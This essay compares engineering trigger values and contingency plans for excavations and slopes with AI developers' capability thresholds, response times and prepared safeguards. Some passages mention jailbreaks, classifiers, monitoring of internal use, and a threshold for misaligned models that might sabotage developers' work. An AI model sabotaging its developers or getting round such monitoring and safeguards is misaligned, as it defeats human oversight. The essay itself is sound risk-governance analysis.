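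Engineers may also be unable to agree on the most probable conditions. Tunnelling in London threatened to disturb the Mansion House, an eighteenth-century building of national importance. Nobody knew how much of the building's stiffness the engineers could rely on, and a large neighbouring building also affected the movements. O'Brien and colleagues write that consensus was impractical and that even unlimited analytical power would not have produced it.

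Their usual answer is progressive modification, which starts from a design whose risk all parties accept, commonly one close to the characteristic estimate. Before each step that relaxes the design, the team meets an independent checker at what O'Brien and colleagues call a verification point. If back-analysis of all the readings indicates that later stages will stay within the limits, the team can make a change it has already planned, such as leaving out a level of props. If there are too few records of similar projects, the team can start with a small trial on site.

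Gaba and McGowan describe a project of a similar kind in Singapore, an excavation more than 40 metres deep in ground full of boulders. The soil was so hard to sample that the engineers worried their characteristic values might be too cautious, and they prepared two designs. The cautious design had up to six levels of temporary struts. The contractor could leave out a level if three conditions held:

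- The wall had moved less than 12 millimetres since the previous level of support.
- The ground next to the site had settled no more than predicted.
- The wall had moved less than 50 millimetres in total.

In the main excavation, the contractor never had to install any of the six levels.

The 12-millimetre condition would have caught a wall that moved too much early, while its total movement was still small. The conditions also put the burden of proof on the team that wanted to use less steel. If an instrument had broken, the contractor would have had no evidence for leaving the struts out. Under Peck's approach, by contrast, a broken instrument means nobody learns that the wall needs more props.

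Similarly, if an AI developer starts with strong safeguards, they stay in place when a test result is missing or doubtful. If the developer instead waits for a test to show danger before adding safeguards, any fault that causes the test to understate the model's capabilities makes a less protected release more likely.

### Current AI thresholds as trigger values

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons involve much less arithmetic than the invented wall. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it has the "ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as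 an example of such a background, but doesn't quantify "significantly". Karnofsky's version, by contrast, gave more than 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance of success.

The threshold for new weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic is more specific here about the people and the harm. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, but without the model it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons' consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. But Anthropic names no measurement that would show when a model can replace the specialist.

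A third threshold, for automated research (AI that does the work of AI researchers), comes much closer to a trigger value. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI abilities. It compares this rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

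"Double" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from better algorithms, for a combined factor of nine. At double the rate, they would gain a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year.

| Anthropic's threshold | Does it name a quantity? | A forecast? | A limit? | A warning level short of it? |
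|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | No, only "significantly" | No | In words, as catastrophic damage | No |
| New chemical and biological weapons | For the harm, but not for the model's ability | No | Yes, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No |
| Automated research | Yes, the rate of progress | Yes, an expected doubling is enough | No, nothing beyond the doubling | No, though Anthropic says earlier thresholds may be sensible |

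The missing numbers matter less for known weapons, because Anthropic already has protections against that danger, the equivalent of having installed the extra props, and plans to maintain or improve them. For new weapons, it plans to extend similar protections to more uses, so it still needs to know when a model is nearing the threshold.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, looked more like a traffic-light system, because it barred deployment at one grade of risk and further development at a higher one. The company still had to judge which grade to give a model. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no fixed responses of this kind.

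### Reading a threshold of two

Anthropic had to apply its research threshold in 2026, and in August it estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

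A site engineer would want to know the margin of error on the 1.97 estimate. If it were accurate to within 10 percent, the true factor could be between about 1.77 and 2.17, so nobody could tell whether it was above or below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". With a warning level of, say, 1.5, Anthropic could have begun acting without first settling whether the factor was above two.

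By November the estimates had changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the confidential material. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its view, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

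The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Acting on an expectation is also good practice. An engineer who forecasts that the next stage of digging will push a wall past its limit acts before the wall gets there. Anthropic had a particular reason to look ahead, because it had admitted in an earlier filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

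On a building site, the engineer writes down the forecasts before digging starts, so the checker can compare them with the readings. Anthropic, by contrast, did not tell readers of its filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This is a real difficulty that engineers rarely face, because a forecast of how far a wall will move is of little use to a rival.

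Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting three quantities that might serve as earlier warnings: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. A developer could forecast the first quantity for its next model and choose the share of research at which it will start preparing stronger safeguards. Nobody yet has a formula connecting that share to the overall rate of progress, so the developer would have to set the warning level cautiously and correct it as results came in.

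### Fixed tests or a reasoned argument

Early versions of Anthropic's policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Since October 2024, Anthropic has instead required a reasoned case that its models are far enough from a threshold. Its current recommendations ask developers to make a "strong argument" that they have kept a given risk low.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Tests fixed in advance may miss new risks, or may be triggered well before a model has the ability that matters. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. It also dropped a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

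These are good reasons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that models that scored well on question sets could still give novices little measurable help with a full sequence of tasks. A developer that had set its trigger as a score on those questions might have acted too early. It could also have missed a danger that nobody had thought of when choosing the tests. An argument can draw on every kind of evidence, including evidence produced after the developer wrote its policy.

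Anthropic also acknowledges the main weakness, which is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. For example, Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had access to some confidential material, and a reader with only the public version would have had a harder time finding the flaws.

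People who write a safety argument usually know which conclusion their employer hopes for. They can select favourable evidence without meaning to, and treat a gap in the evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fixed test is cruder, but it can produce a result that the person who chose it didn't want. If a wall's measured movement is 85 millimetres, it has passed a limit of 80, however good the engineer's explanation is.

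Geotechnical engineers use both arguments and fixed numbers. Nobody can answer O'Brien and colleagues' ten questions by formula, and setting a trigger takes as much judgement as Anthropic's reasoned cases do. But engineers do most of this reasoning before the dig, when they don't yet know the readings. Singapore has made this a formal procedure for deep excavations. Designers prepare both a characteristic and a most probable scenario, which an independent checker and the authorities must approve. The team then follows a decision framework at each stage to choose between the two scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues note that contractors often find the cost hard to accept, since they pay for the extra design, site investigation and monitoring even if ground conditions never allow savings.

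An AI developer could divide the work in a similar way. Before training a model, it would publish, or give to an outside reviewer, its most probable and most unfavourable forecasts for a few test results and the score at which stronger safeguards become the default. If a result passed that score, the developer could still argue that the test was misleading, but the safeguards would apply while the reviewer considered the argument. The developer could replace a test that had stopped working, but only before seeing the new model's score.

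## Leaving enough time between the trigger and the harm

The example wall still needs a red trigger, set far enough below 77 millimetres that people can finish responding before the wall moves from the trigger value to the performance limit. O'Brien and colleagues call this time factor a "fundamental criterion" of the observational method.

### Completing the wall

The response time starts when the wall passes the trigger, even if nobody knows yet. Suppose the crew reads the instrument once a day, so the movement could go unseen for up to a day. The engineer takes a day to check the reading and another to agree with the contractor on what to do, and the crew needs four days to install the extra props. If the wall could move 2 millimetres a day, it would travel 14 millimetres in those seven days, and the red trigger is 80 − 14 − 3 = 63 millimetres. The amber zone then runs from 46 to 63 millimetres.

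If the wall could move 6 millimetres a day, it would travel 42 millimetres in the same week, and the trigger would be 80 − 42 − 3 = 35 millimetres. But the engineer expects even a sound wall to move 40 millimetres, so no trigger value is usable. With a trigger of 35, the crew would install the extra props on every such job, which would make them part of the basic design.

The engineer can still make the plan work by shortening the response. If the crew could install the props in one day instead of four, the trigger at 6 millimetres a day would be 53 millimetres, which is above the green zone. Less frequent readings would lower the trigger. With weekly readings, the original response could take 13 days, and the trigger would fall to 51 even at 2 millimetres a day.

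The speed is usually the hardest of these numbers to know, and it has to be the fastest that the worst credible conditions could produce. O'Brien and colleagues say that a major remaining uncertainty is how the ground moves over time as groundwater pressures build up or drain away. In one of their examples, at Limehouse Basin in London, a trial on a propped wall of steel sheets indicated that the wall might fail within seven days. That was too soon for any contingency measure, so the engineers could not safely use the method there.

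### Triggers based on speed

A trigger of 63 millimetres leaves enough time only if the wall moves at 2 millimetres a day or less. Suppose the wall has moved 50 millimetres, well inside the amber zone, but is now moving 6 millimetres a day. It will reach 77 millimetres in four and a half days, so a crew that needs seven days to respond is already too late. Engineers therefore set triggers on speed as well as position. The simplest rule is to divide the remaining distance by the current speed and act before the result falls to the response time. This assumes a steady speed, but ground that is about to fail often accelerates.

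The usual way to forecast the failure of an accelerating slope comes from experiments by Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*. Fukuzono built large model slopes of loam and sand, and applied artificial rain until they failed, while instruments recorded how the surface moved. In many slopes close to failure, the acceleration is roughly proportional to the square of the speed. If so, the inverse of the speed falls in a straight line:

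1/v = A × (F − t)

Here v is the speed, t is the time, F is the time of failure and A is a constant for the slope. An engineer plots 1/v against time, extends the line down to zero and reads off F. For example, if a slope moves 10 millimetres a day on day 0 and 20 on day 10, the inverse speed has halved from 0.1 to 0.05. The extended line reaches zero ten days later, so the engineer forecasts failure on day 20.

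*Guidelines on the use of inverse velocity method* (Carlà, Intrieri and colleagues, 2016) lists the method's assumptions. The slope has to creep before it fails, which rules out brittle failures. The load and the way the slope deforms must stay the same. If the acceleration follows some other power of the speed, the line bends and the forecast is wrong. The formula also makes the speed infinite at failure, which is impossible.

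Measurement noise adds further errors. When Carlà and colleagues reanalysed records of the 2002 rockslide at Monte Beni, the raw readings gave a failure date 4.5 days too early. Averaging each speed over three readings reduced the error to 1.1 days, but averaging over seven made the forecast 4.3 days too late. The longer average did better on some other records, and engineers can usually tell which average is best only after the collapse.

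Carlà and colleagues therefore propose two alarms instead of a single date. The first goes off when a short-term average of the slope's speed rises above a longer-term one, which suggests the slope has begun to accelerate. The second goes off at the start of a window built around two forecasts of when the slope will fail. At Monte Beni, the readings up to 2 December would have given a window from 23 December to 2 January, and the slope fell on 28 December.

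A late forecast is dangerous because the wall collapses before the forecast time. Cabrejo-Liévano (2013), in *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty*, applied the method to 74 collapses of mine walls and found that forecasts were more likely to be late than early. One reason is that the method forecasts collapse when the line reaches zero, which would require infinite speed, and a real wall collapses before then. For the high walls in the sample, when speeds were calculated over one hour, 5 percent of collapses came at least eight and a half hours before the forecast time. When speeds were calculated over 24 hours, 5 percent came more than 21 hours before it. Cabrejo-Liévano recommends clearing the area that much earlier than the forecast time.

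A mine can work with margins like these because people and trucks can leave in hours. When the response takes longer, the acceleration has to show earlier. Rose and Hungr's *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines* reports that engineers forecast three large slope failures between two weeks and three months ahead.

### The slope that seemed to obey the lake

At the Vajont reservoir in the Italian Alps, operators measured a creeping hillside for three years and believed they could control its speed. The power company SADE began filling the reservoir in 1960. That October, as the lake approached 650 metres above sea level, the slope of Monte Toc was moving more than 30 millimetres a day, and a crack about 2 kilometres long opened across it. In November, 700,000 cubic metres of rock slid into the water.

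*History of the 1963 Vaiont slide* (Semenza and Ghirotti, 2000) describes what followed. Semenza had helped identify the ancient landslide on this slope before the disaster. Leopold Müller, a consultant to the project, concluded that nobody could stop the slide completely. Draining the rock, cementing it, removing millions of cubic metres and building a buttress at its foot all looked impractical. The operators could still change the level of the lake. When they lowered it to 600 metres, the movement stopped. They then raised it to 700 metres by December 1962, and the slope sped up to 15 millimetres a day. They lowered it to 650 metres, and the movement stopped again.

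According to *The Vaiont (Vajont) landslide of 1963* (Petley, 2008), this experience confirmed the engineers' belief that they could control the landslide by changing the lake's level. Müller thought the rock moved when water soaked it for the first time, so refilling the lake to a level it had already reached should be fairly safe. In spring 1963 the slope stayed still until the lake passed 700 metres, which seemed to prove him right.

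The engineers also thought they knew the worst that could happen. They calculated that water would not go over the dam unless the slide filled the reservoir within ten minutes. *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013) reports that 700 metres was considered a cautious lake level because of tests on a scale model, which used gravel for the landslide. By early September 1963 the lake was at 710 metres.

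The slope was speeding up by the end of August, but the operators did not start lowering the lake until 27 September, when the slope was moving about 20 millimetres a day. Semenza and Ghirotti cannot explain the delay but suggest that a change of management from SADE to the state company ENEL may have slowed decisions. This time the slope kept accelerating as the lake fell, and by 9 October it was moving up to 200 millimetres a day. That night some 270 million cubic metres of rock slid into the lake in less than a minute and pushed a wave over the dam, destroying the town of Longarone and several villages. Genevois and Tecca put the death toll at about 2,000, and Petley puts it at 2,500.

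The measurements were good enough to show the danger, but the operators were wrong about what governed the slope's speed. Two cycles of filling and lowering the lake had looked like successful tests of their control. Lowering it may have made the slope less stable, because water trapped in the rock could not drain as fast as the lake fell. Müller had predicted in 1961 that the slope would move fast as the lake was lowered.

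The response was also far too slow. The previous lowering had taken about four months, and this one began 12 days before the collapse. Carlà and colleagues give a curve, fitted after the event, in which the speed in millimetres a day is 270 divided by the number of days left. At 20 millimetres a day, the curve gives 13.5 days, close to the actual time left. To leave four months, the operators would have had to act at about 2 millimetres a day. But they had seen the slope reach 15 millimetres a day in 1962 and then stop, so an alarm at 2 would have looked much too cautious. As with the fast-moving wall, the trigger would have been below the speed people had come to regard as normal.

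Evacuation was a quicker response. Carlà and colleagues found that applying the inverse-velocity method to smoothed readings from one marker on the slope could have given the correct date of the slope's failure about ten days ahead. Nobody had that method in 1963, but ten days would have been enough to empty the towns. An AI developer that relies on a slow safeguard, such as rebuilding its security, could similarly keep a faster one ready, such as withdrawing a model from use.

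### From millimetres to doublings

AI capabilities tend to grow exponentially, so the margin between the trigger and the limit has to be a ratio rather than a fixed difference. If a measured capability doubles every d months and the response takes T months, the trigger has to be lower than the limit by a factor of 2^(T/d). With a doubling time of four months and a response time of eight months, the capability doubles twice during the response, so the trigger must be a quarter of the limit.

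The most widely used growth estimates are based on METR's time horizons. METR estimates how long each task in a large set would take a human expert, then fits a curve for each model it tests, relating task length to the model's chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent growth has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's October 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158).

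The table shows what this does to the trigger, assuming an eight-month response and an invented limit of 100 hours.

| Doubling time | Factor between trigger and limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 trend) | 2.2 | 45 hours |
| 158 days | 2.9 | 34 hours |
| 129 days (the October 2026 estimate) | 3.7 | 27 hours |
| 104 days | 5.1 | 20 hours |
| 65 days (if growth became twice as fast again) | 13 | 7.5 hours |

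The last row is hypothetical but worth planning for. In its November assessment, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That estimate uses a different scale from time horizons, so it does not mean that the doubling time has halved. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up, although it had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

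Measurement error lowers the trigger further. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value can be five and a half times the estimate, a trigger of 27 hours has to come down to about 5, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already well above that. On these figures, a developer with a 100-hour limit and an eight-month response time would have had no usable trigger and would have needed to start work on the safeguards at once.

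Capabilities also arrive in jumps. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours and came out only two and a half months earlier. A wall moves continuously from the trigger to the limit, but one new model can skip most of the margin between them.

AI developers have an advantage over engineers with a moving wall, because they can stop training or hold back a release, and a model will not become more capable on its own. Threshold commitments include delay for this reason, so a developer that really would wait eight months could manage with a smaller margin. But a smaller margin makes the wait longer and more expensive, and increases the temptation to decide that the trigger was too strict. Waiting also doesn't slow rivals or a thief who already has the weights.

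### What time horizons leave out

A time horizon mostly measures work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

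The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The horizon here is the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so test results may overstate both how much useful ability models have and how fast it doubles. A growing gap is harder to correct for than a constant one, such as the error of a gauge that always reads high.

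There is also no known time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous. The software tasks used to measure time horizons do not test whether a model can help with the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. A developer would need a growth rate for each threatening ability, and nobody has published a good one for most of them. The time-horizon figures are more useful as a warning about how much can change during a slow response than as trigger values.

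Finally, the readings can be late. METR measures public models, sometimes long after release, and skips some. Each month of delay adds a month to the response time, which at the October growth rate means about 17 percent more growth.

### Anthropic's margins, from compute to calendar

Anthropic originally built a margin of this kind into its policy. It tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and for every three months of improvements made after the main training. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold.

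The two factors need to be read together, because a model could pass a test just short of the warning point and then grow fourfold before the next one, leaving a margin of only 1.5 times. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's own example of normal progress, growing by that much would take about two months, or one month if progress were twice as fast. Any safeguard that took longer to build would be late unless the company paused to wait for it.

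In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and asked for informal estimates of how further development would affect its models' abilities. It kept the fourfold testing interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

This can be a sensible trade. On the example wall, an instrument accurate to 1 millimetre instead of 3 would raise the trigger by 2 millimetres, enough to allow one more day of waiting at 2 millimetres a day. At the October 2026 growth rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.7 in six. The longer interval is therefore worthwhile if the extra work reduces the possible underestimate by a factor of more than about 1.6, the ratio between those two growth factors. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison, and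 growth was probably slower when it made the change.

The current policy sets intervals for reports instead of tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the information in the last one can therefore be seven months old. Anthropic also analyses a new public model at release if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

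Anthropic has a separate rule for models it uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly, either from automated research or from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days run from that determination, so the model may have been in use for longer. The rule does not cover chemical and biological weapons, presumably because outsiders would have to steal an internal model to misuse it.

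OpenAI's first framework set a lower risk threshold for barring deployment than for barring further development, so internal work on a model could continue after it became too risky to deploy. The time a model took to get from the first threshold to the second was in effect the margin for that work. Under Google DeepMind's original case-by-case approach, nobody could work out in advance whether there would be time to put safeguards in place.

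Internal models matter for timing because developers use them to build the next models. If they speed up research, the doubling time shrinks while the reporting intervals stay the same. Growth over six months is a factor of 2.7 at a doubling time of 129 days, and a factor of seven at 65 days.

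## Preparing the response before it is needed

When the example wall reaches its red trigger at 63 millimetres, the engineer counts on the crew installing the extra props in four days. If nobody has designed those props, or the steel is still in a supplier's yard, the job could take four weeks, and the wall could pass its limit long before then. Engineers calculate the trigger from the response time, so the trigger is also wrong if the response isn't ready.

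Engineers who skip this preparation are the ones Peck accused of "lip service", in the passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote.

### What a real contingency measure needs

The fourth level of props on the 12-metre basement is a real contingency measure only if the engineer can answer yes to five questions.

- Does it deal with a named problem? Props hold back a wall that is moving inwards, but do nothing about water coming up through the floor of the dig.
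- Has someone shown that it works? The next edition of Eurocode 7 requires designers to check every version of the design against both collapse and excessive movement.
- Are the materials on site?
- Does a particular crew know that the job is theirs?
- Can that crew finish within the response time?

In their paper on reaching agreement, O'Brien and colleagues write that simplicity and speed are usually key, and that a well-chosen measure can make the observational method usable where it otherwise would not be. At Heathrow, a team building a small road tunnel on a cramped site had no good way to keep conventional props in reserve, so it planned to use struts made from blinding, the rough concrete that crews pour on the floor of an excavation. At Wembley Stadium, the engineers worried most that groups of foundation piles would rotate too far under complicated loads. They chose a concrete counterweight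 that the crew could put in place quickly with equipment already on site.

A trial can also settle whether a measure is needed. On the Limehouse Link, a road tunnel in London, the parties disagreed about whether to include a middle level of props. The team installed the props in a trial section but left a 25-millimetre gap between each one and the wall. The props would have supported the wall if it had moved further than expected. The gaps never closed, so the props carried no load and the team could do without them.

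### Mining's written plans

Mines use written trigger action response plans to set out what people must do as conditions move away from normal. Coal Services' *Developing and Reviewing Emergency Preparedness Response Plans for Tailings Dams* (2025) quotes an industry definition of such a plan as a "series of thresholds corresponding to increasing concern or risk". It also warns that a mine may own a lot of emergency equipment without having worked out which risks the equipment is for.

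Road builders use these plans too. *Bastin Road at Bastin Hill Erosion* (Dorsey, 2025) includes this row in a plan for an eroded slope in British Columbia.

| Monitoring method | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visual inspection by a ministry representative and the contractor | Few or no visible signs of slope movement or instability | Construction can go ahead without limitations |

Even this all-clear depends on an inspection, so the condition for carrying on is not met if nobody looked at the slope that day. The next trigger in the plan is a shallow slide that brings material down the slope.

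Other plans set numerical triggers. At the Cowal gold mine in Australia, the lowest of four levels in Evolution Mining's *TARP Subsidence* (2022) covers movement of less than 1 millimetre in a day and less than 2 millimetres in a week. The company took its trigger levels from mines with similar rock and monitoring, and planned to refine them once it had its own baseline. OceanaGold's *Waihi Emergency Principal Control Plan*, for a mine in New Zealand, divides its instructions for a pit-wall failure by role. The person who takes emergency calls has separate instructions, which require no action at the lowest level.

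In January 2019, a dam holding tailings, the waste left after processing ore, collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, Mining Weekly reported. In response, the United Nations Environment Programme, an investors' group and a mining industry council convened the Global Tailings Review, which published the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* in August 2020. The standard requires operators to appoint a responsible engineer for each facility and to deal promptly with any performance outside the expected range, through trigger action response plans or other critical controls.

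### Bingham Canyon, 2013

A prepared response prevented any deaths when one wall of the 970-metre-deep Bingham Canyon copper mine, near Salt Lake City, collapsed on 10 April 2013. Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams (2025) explain that the mine keeps its slopes steep to reach more ore with less digging, so its plans have to balance safety against production. Some wall movement is normal there, so a trigger set at any movement would constantly close the mine.

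The operator, Kennecott Utah Copper, watched the slopes with radar, automated surveying and extensometers, which measure how much cracks widen. Krahulec's *Bingham Canyon's Manefay Landslides and the Future of the Mine* reports that the instruments detected instability in November 2012. KSL's *Kennecott planned for imminent slide months in advance*, a local news report, dates the first drastic movement to February. The company closed and moved a visitor centre that stood on the unstable ground, and warned nearby residents.

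On 10 April, the slope was moving about 2 inches (50 millimetres) a day, and all employees left the mine at 11 a.m. The wall collapsed at 9:30 that evening and a second slide followed about an hour and a half later, but nobody was hurt. *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data* (Pankow, Moore and colleagues, 2014) puts the deposit at about 65 million cubic metres.

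The company had also moved its machines to the far side of the pit, but the slide reached them there. It hit 14 haul trucks and three shovels. Replacing them all would have cost around $205 million at Krahulec's prices of about $5 million a truck and $45 million a shovel, although the company repaired some. The slide also buried the main road into the pit, and early estimates put the total cost near $1 billion.

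Kennecott had predicted the collapse two months ahead but had misjudged what kind of slide it would be. According to Brad Ross, who led the mine's technical planning after the collapse, the team had seen many smaller failures in the pit and expected another like them, but the rock broke up and flowed at more than 70 miles an hour (summarized in Petley, 2017, *The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure*). Presentation slides from Rio Tinto (2014), Kennecott's parent company, give an impact area of 10 percent of the pit floor, apparently the forecast, and an actual figure of 95 percent.

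Ross thinks outside experts might have questioned the team's assumptions, though he doubts that anyone could have foreseen such an extreme event. Pankow and colleagues give the first view some support, because they found that the rock travelled a distance within the normal range for slides of that size worldwide. The team had compared the slope with earlier failures in its own pit, none of which was nearly as large.

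Clearing the whole mine worked even though the forecast was wrong, because it did not depend on predicting where the rock would go. Moving the machines across the pit was safe only if that prediction was right. AI safeguards also differ in how much they depend on predicting the danger. Taking a model out of service stops its users from misusing it, even in ways nobody thought of, while a filter for questions about biological weapons helps only with the dangers its designers had in mind.

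### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

The clearest AI case of a response prepared in advance is Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, seven months before it needed them, Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding description of what it planned, which it still keeps on its policy page. The protections against misuse had four layers:

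- Access controls, with exemptions for vetted users.
- Classifiers that screen both questions and answers as they pass.
- Slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations in more depth.
- Detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), with procedures for patching them quickly.

Anthropic was still building these layers, though many of its planned security measures were already in place. The full list included requiring several people to authorize access to a model's weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

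Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not shown that the model had crossed it. For the example wall, the equivalent would be installing the extra props after an ambiguous amber reading.

Having the safeguards ready made this caution practical. If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, the main downside was some needless screening of harmless questions. Without finished safeguards, it would have had to hold back a major release on uncertain evidence, giving it a strong motive to read that evidence favourably. Preparation therefore makes it easier to admit that a trigger may have been reached and speeds up the response.

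On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is plausible, but an independent checker on a building site would closely examine a prop redesigned to carry less load a week before installation.

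Testing for weaknesses has continued since then. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through bug bounties. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with the results of bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

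This helps Anthropic find weaknesses but does not measure how few remain. Anthropic declines to guarantee that the safeguards will hold against attackers who keep adapting. Engineers can rely on a check of a wall's props for longer than Anthropic can rely on a test of its safeguards, because the soil behind the wall does not adapt.

### OpenAI's precautions

OpenAI has also acted without proof that a model was dangerous. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It applied its safeguards for that level without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

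Cybersecurity needs a different response from biology because network defenders often ask the same questions as attackers. A model that refuses all these questions also stops helping the defenders. OpenAI therefore combined monitoring with a program that gives vetted users more help. The program can work only if the vetting is already running when the model is released, just as the props must be on site before the wall moves.

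### Which responses exist

The table compares the responses in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, with those in the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misalignment, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend and might sabotage their work. The ratings in the misalignment row come from the list of claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

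| Threshold | Named response | What the developer has put into use or shown | What remains an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | In use since May 2025, with regular testing | Staying ahead of attackers who adapt |
| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards at least as strong, covering more uses | The existing ASL-3 safeguards | Stopping well-funded teams from jailbreaking or stealing a model |
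| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Public reports on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Monitoring of internal use. Anthropic rates it "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and better jailbreak-finding | Jailbreak-finding for biological weapons | Security against the world's best-resourced attackers |
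| OpenAI: high capability in biology or cybersecurity | Adequate safeguards before release | In use since July 2025 for biology and February 2026 for cybersecurity | Staying ahead of attackers who adapt |
| OpenAI: critical capability | A halt to development until it has specified adequate safeguards | None | The safeguards themselves |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended a security level for each threshold but left limits on a model's use to a case-by-case argument, so it specified only part of the response in advance.

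Developers are best prepared for misuse of models by ordinary customers, whose conversations they can screen. They are least prepared for automated research, and Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met that threshold. Its named response includes "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, which it had launched by April. Judged by the five questions for a contingency measure, these projects address a named problem and can be staffed, but nobody has yet shown that the results will work or how long they will take.

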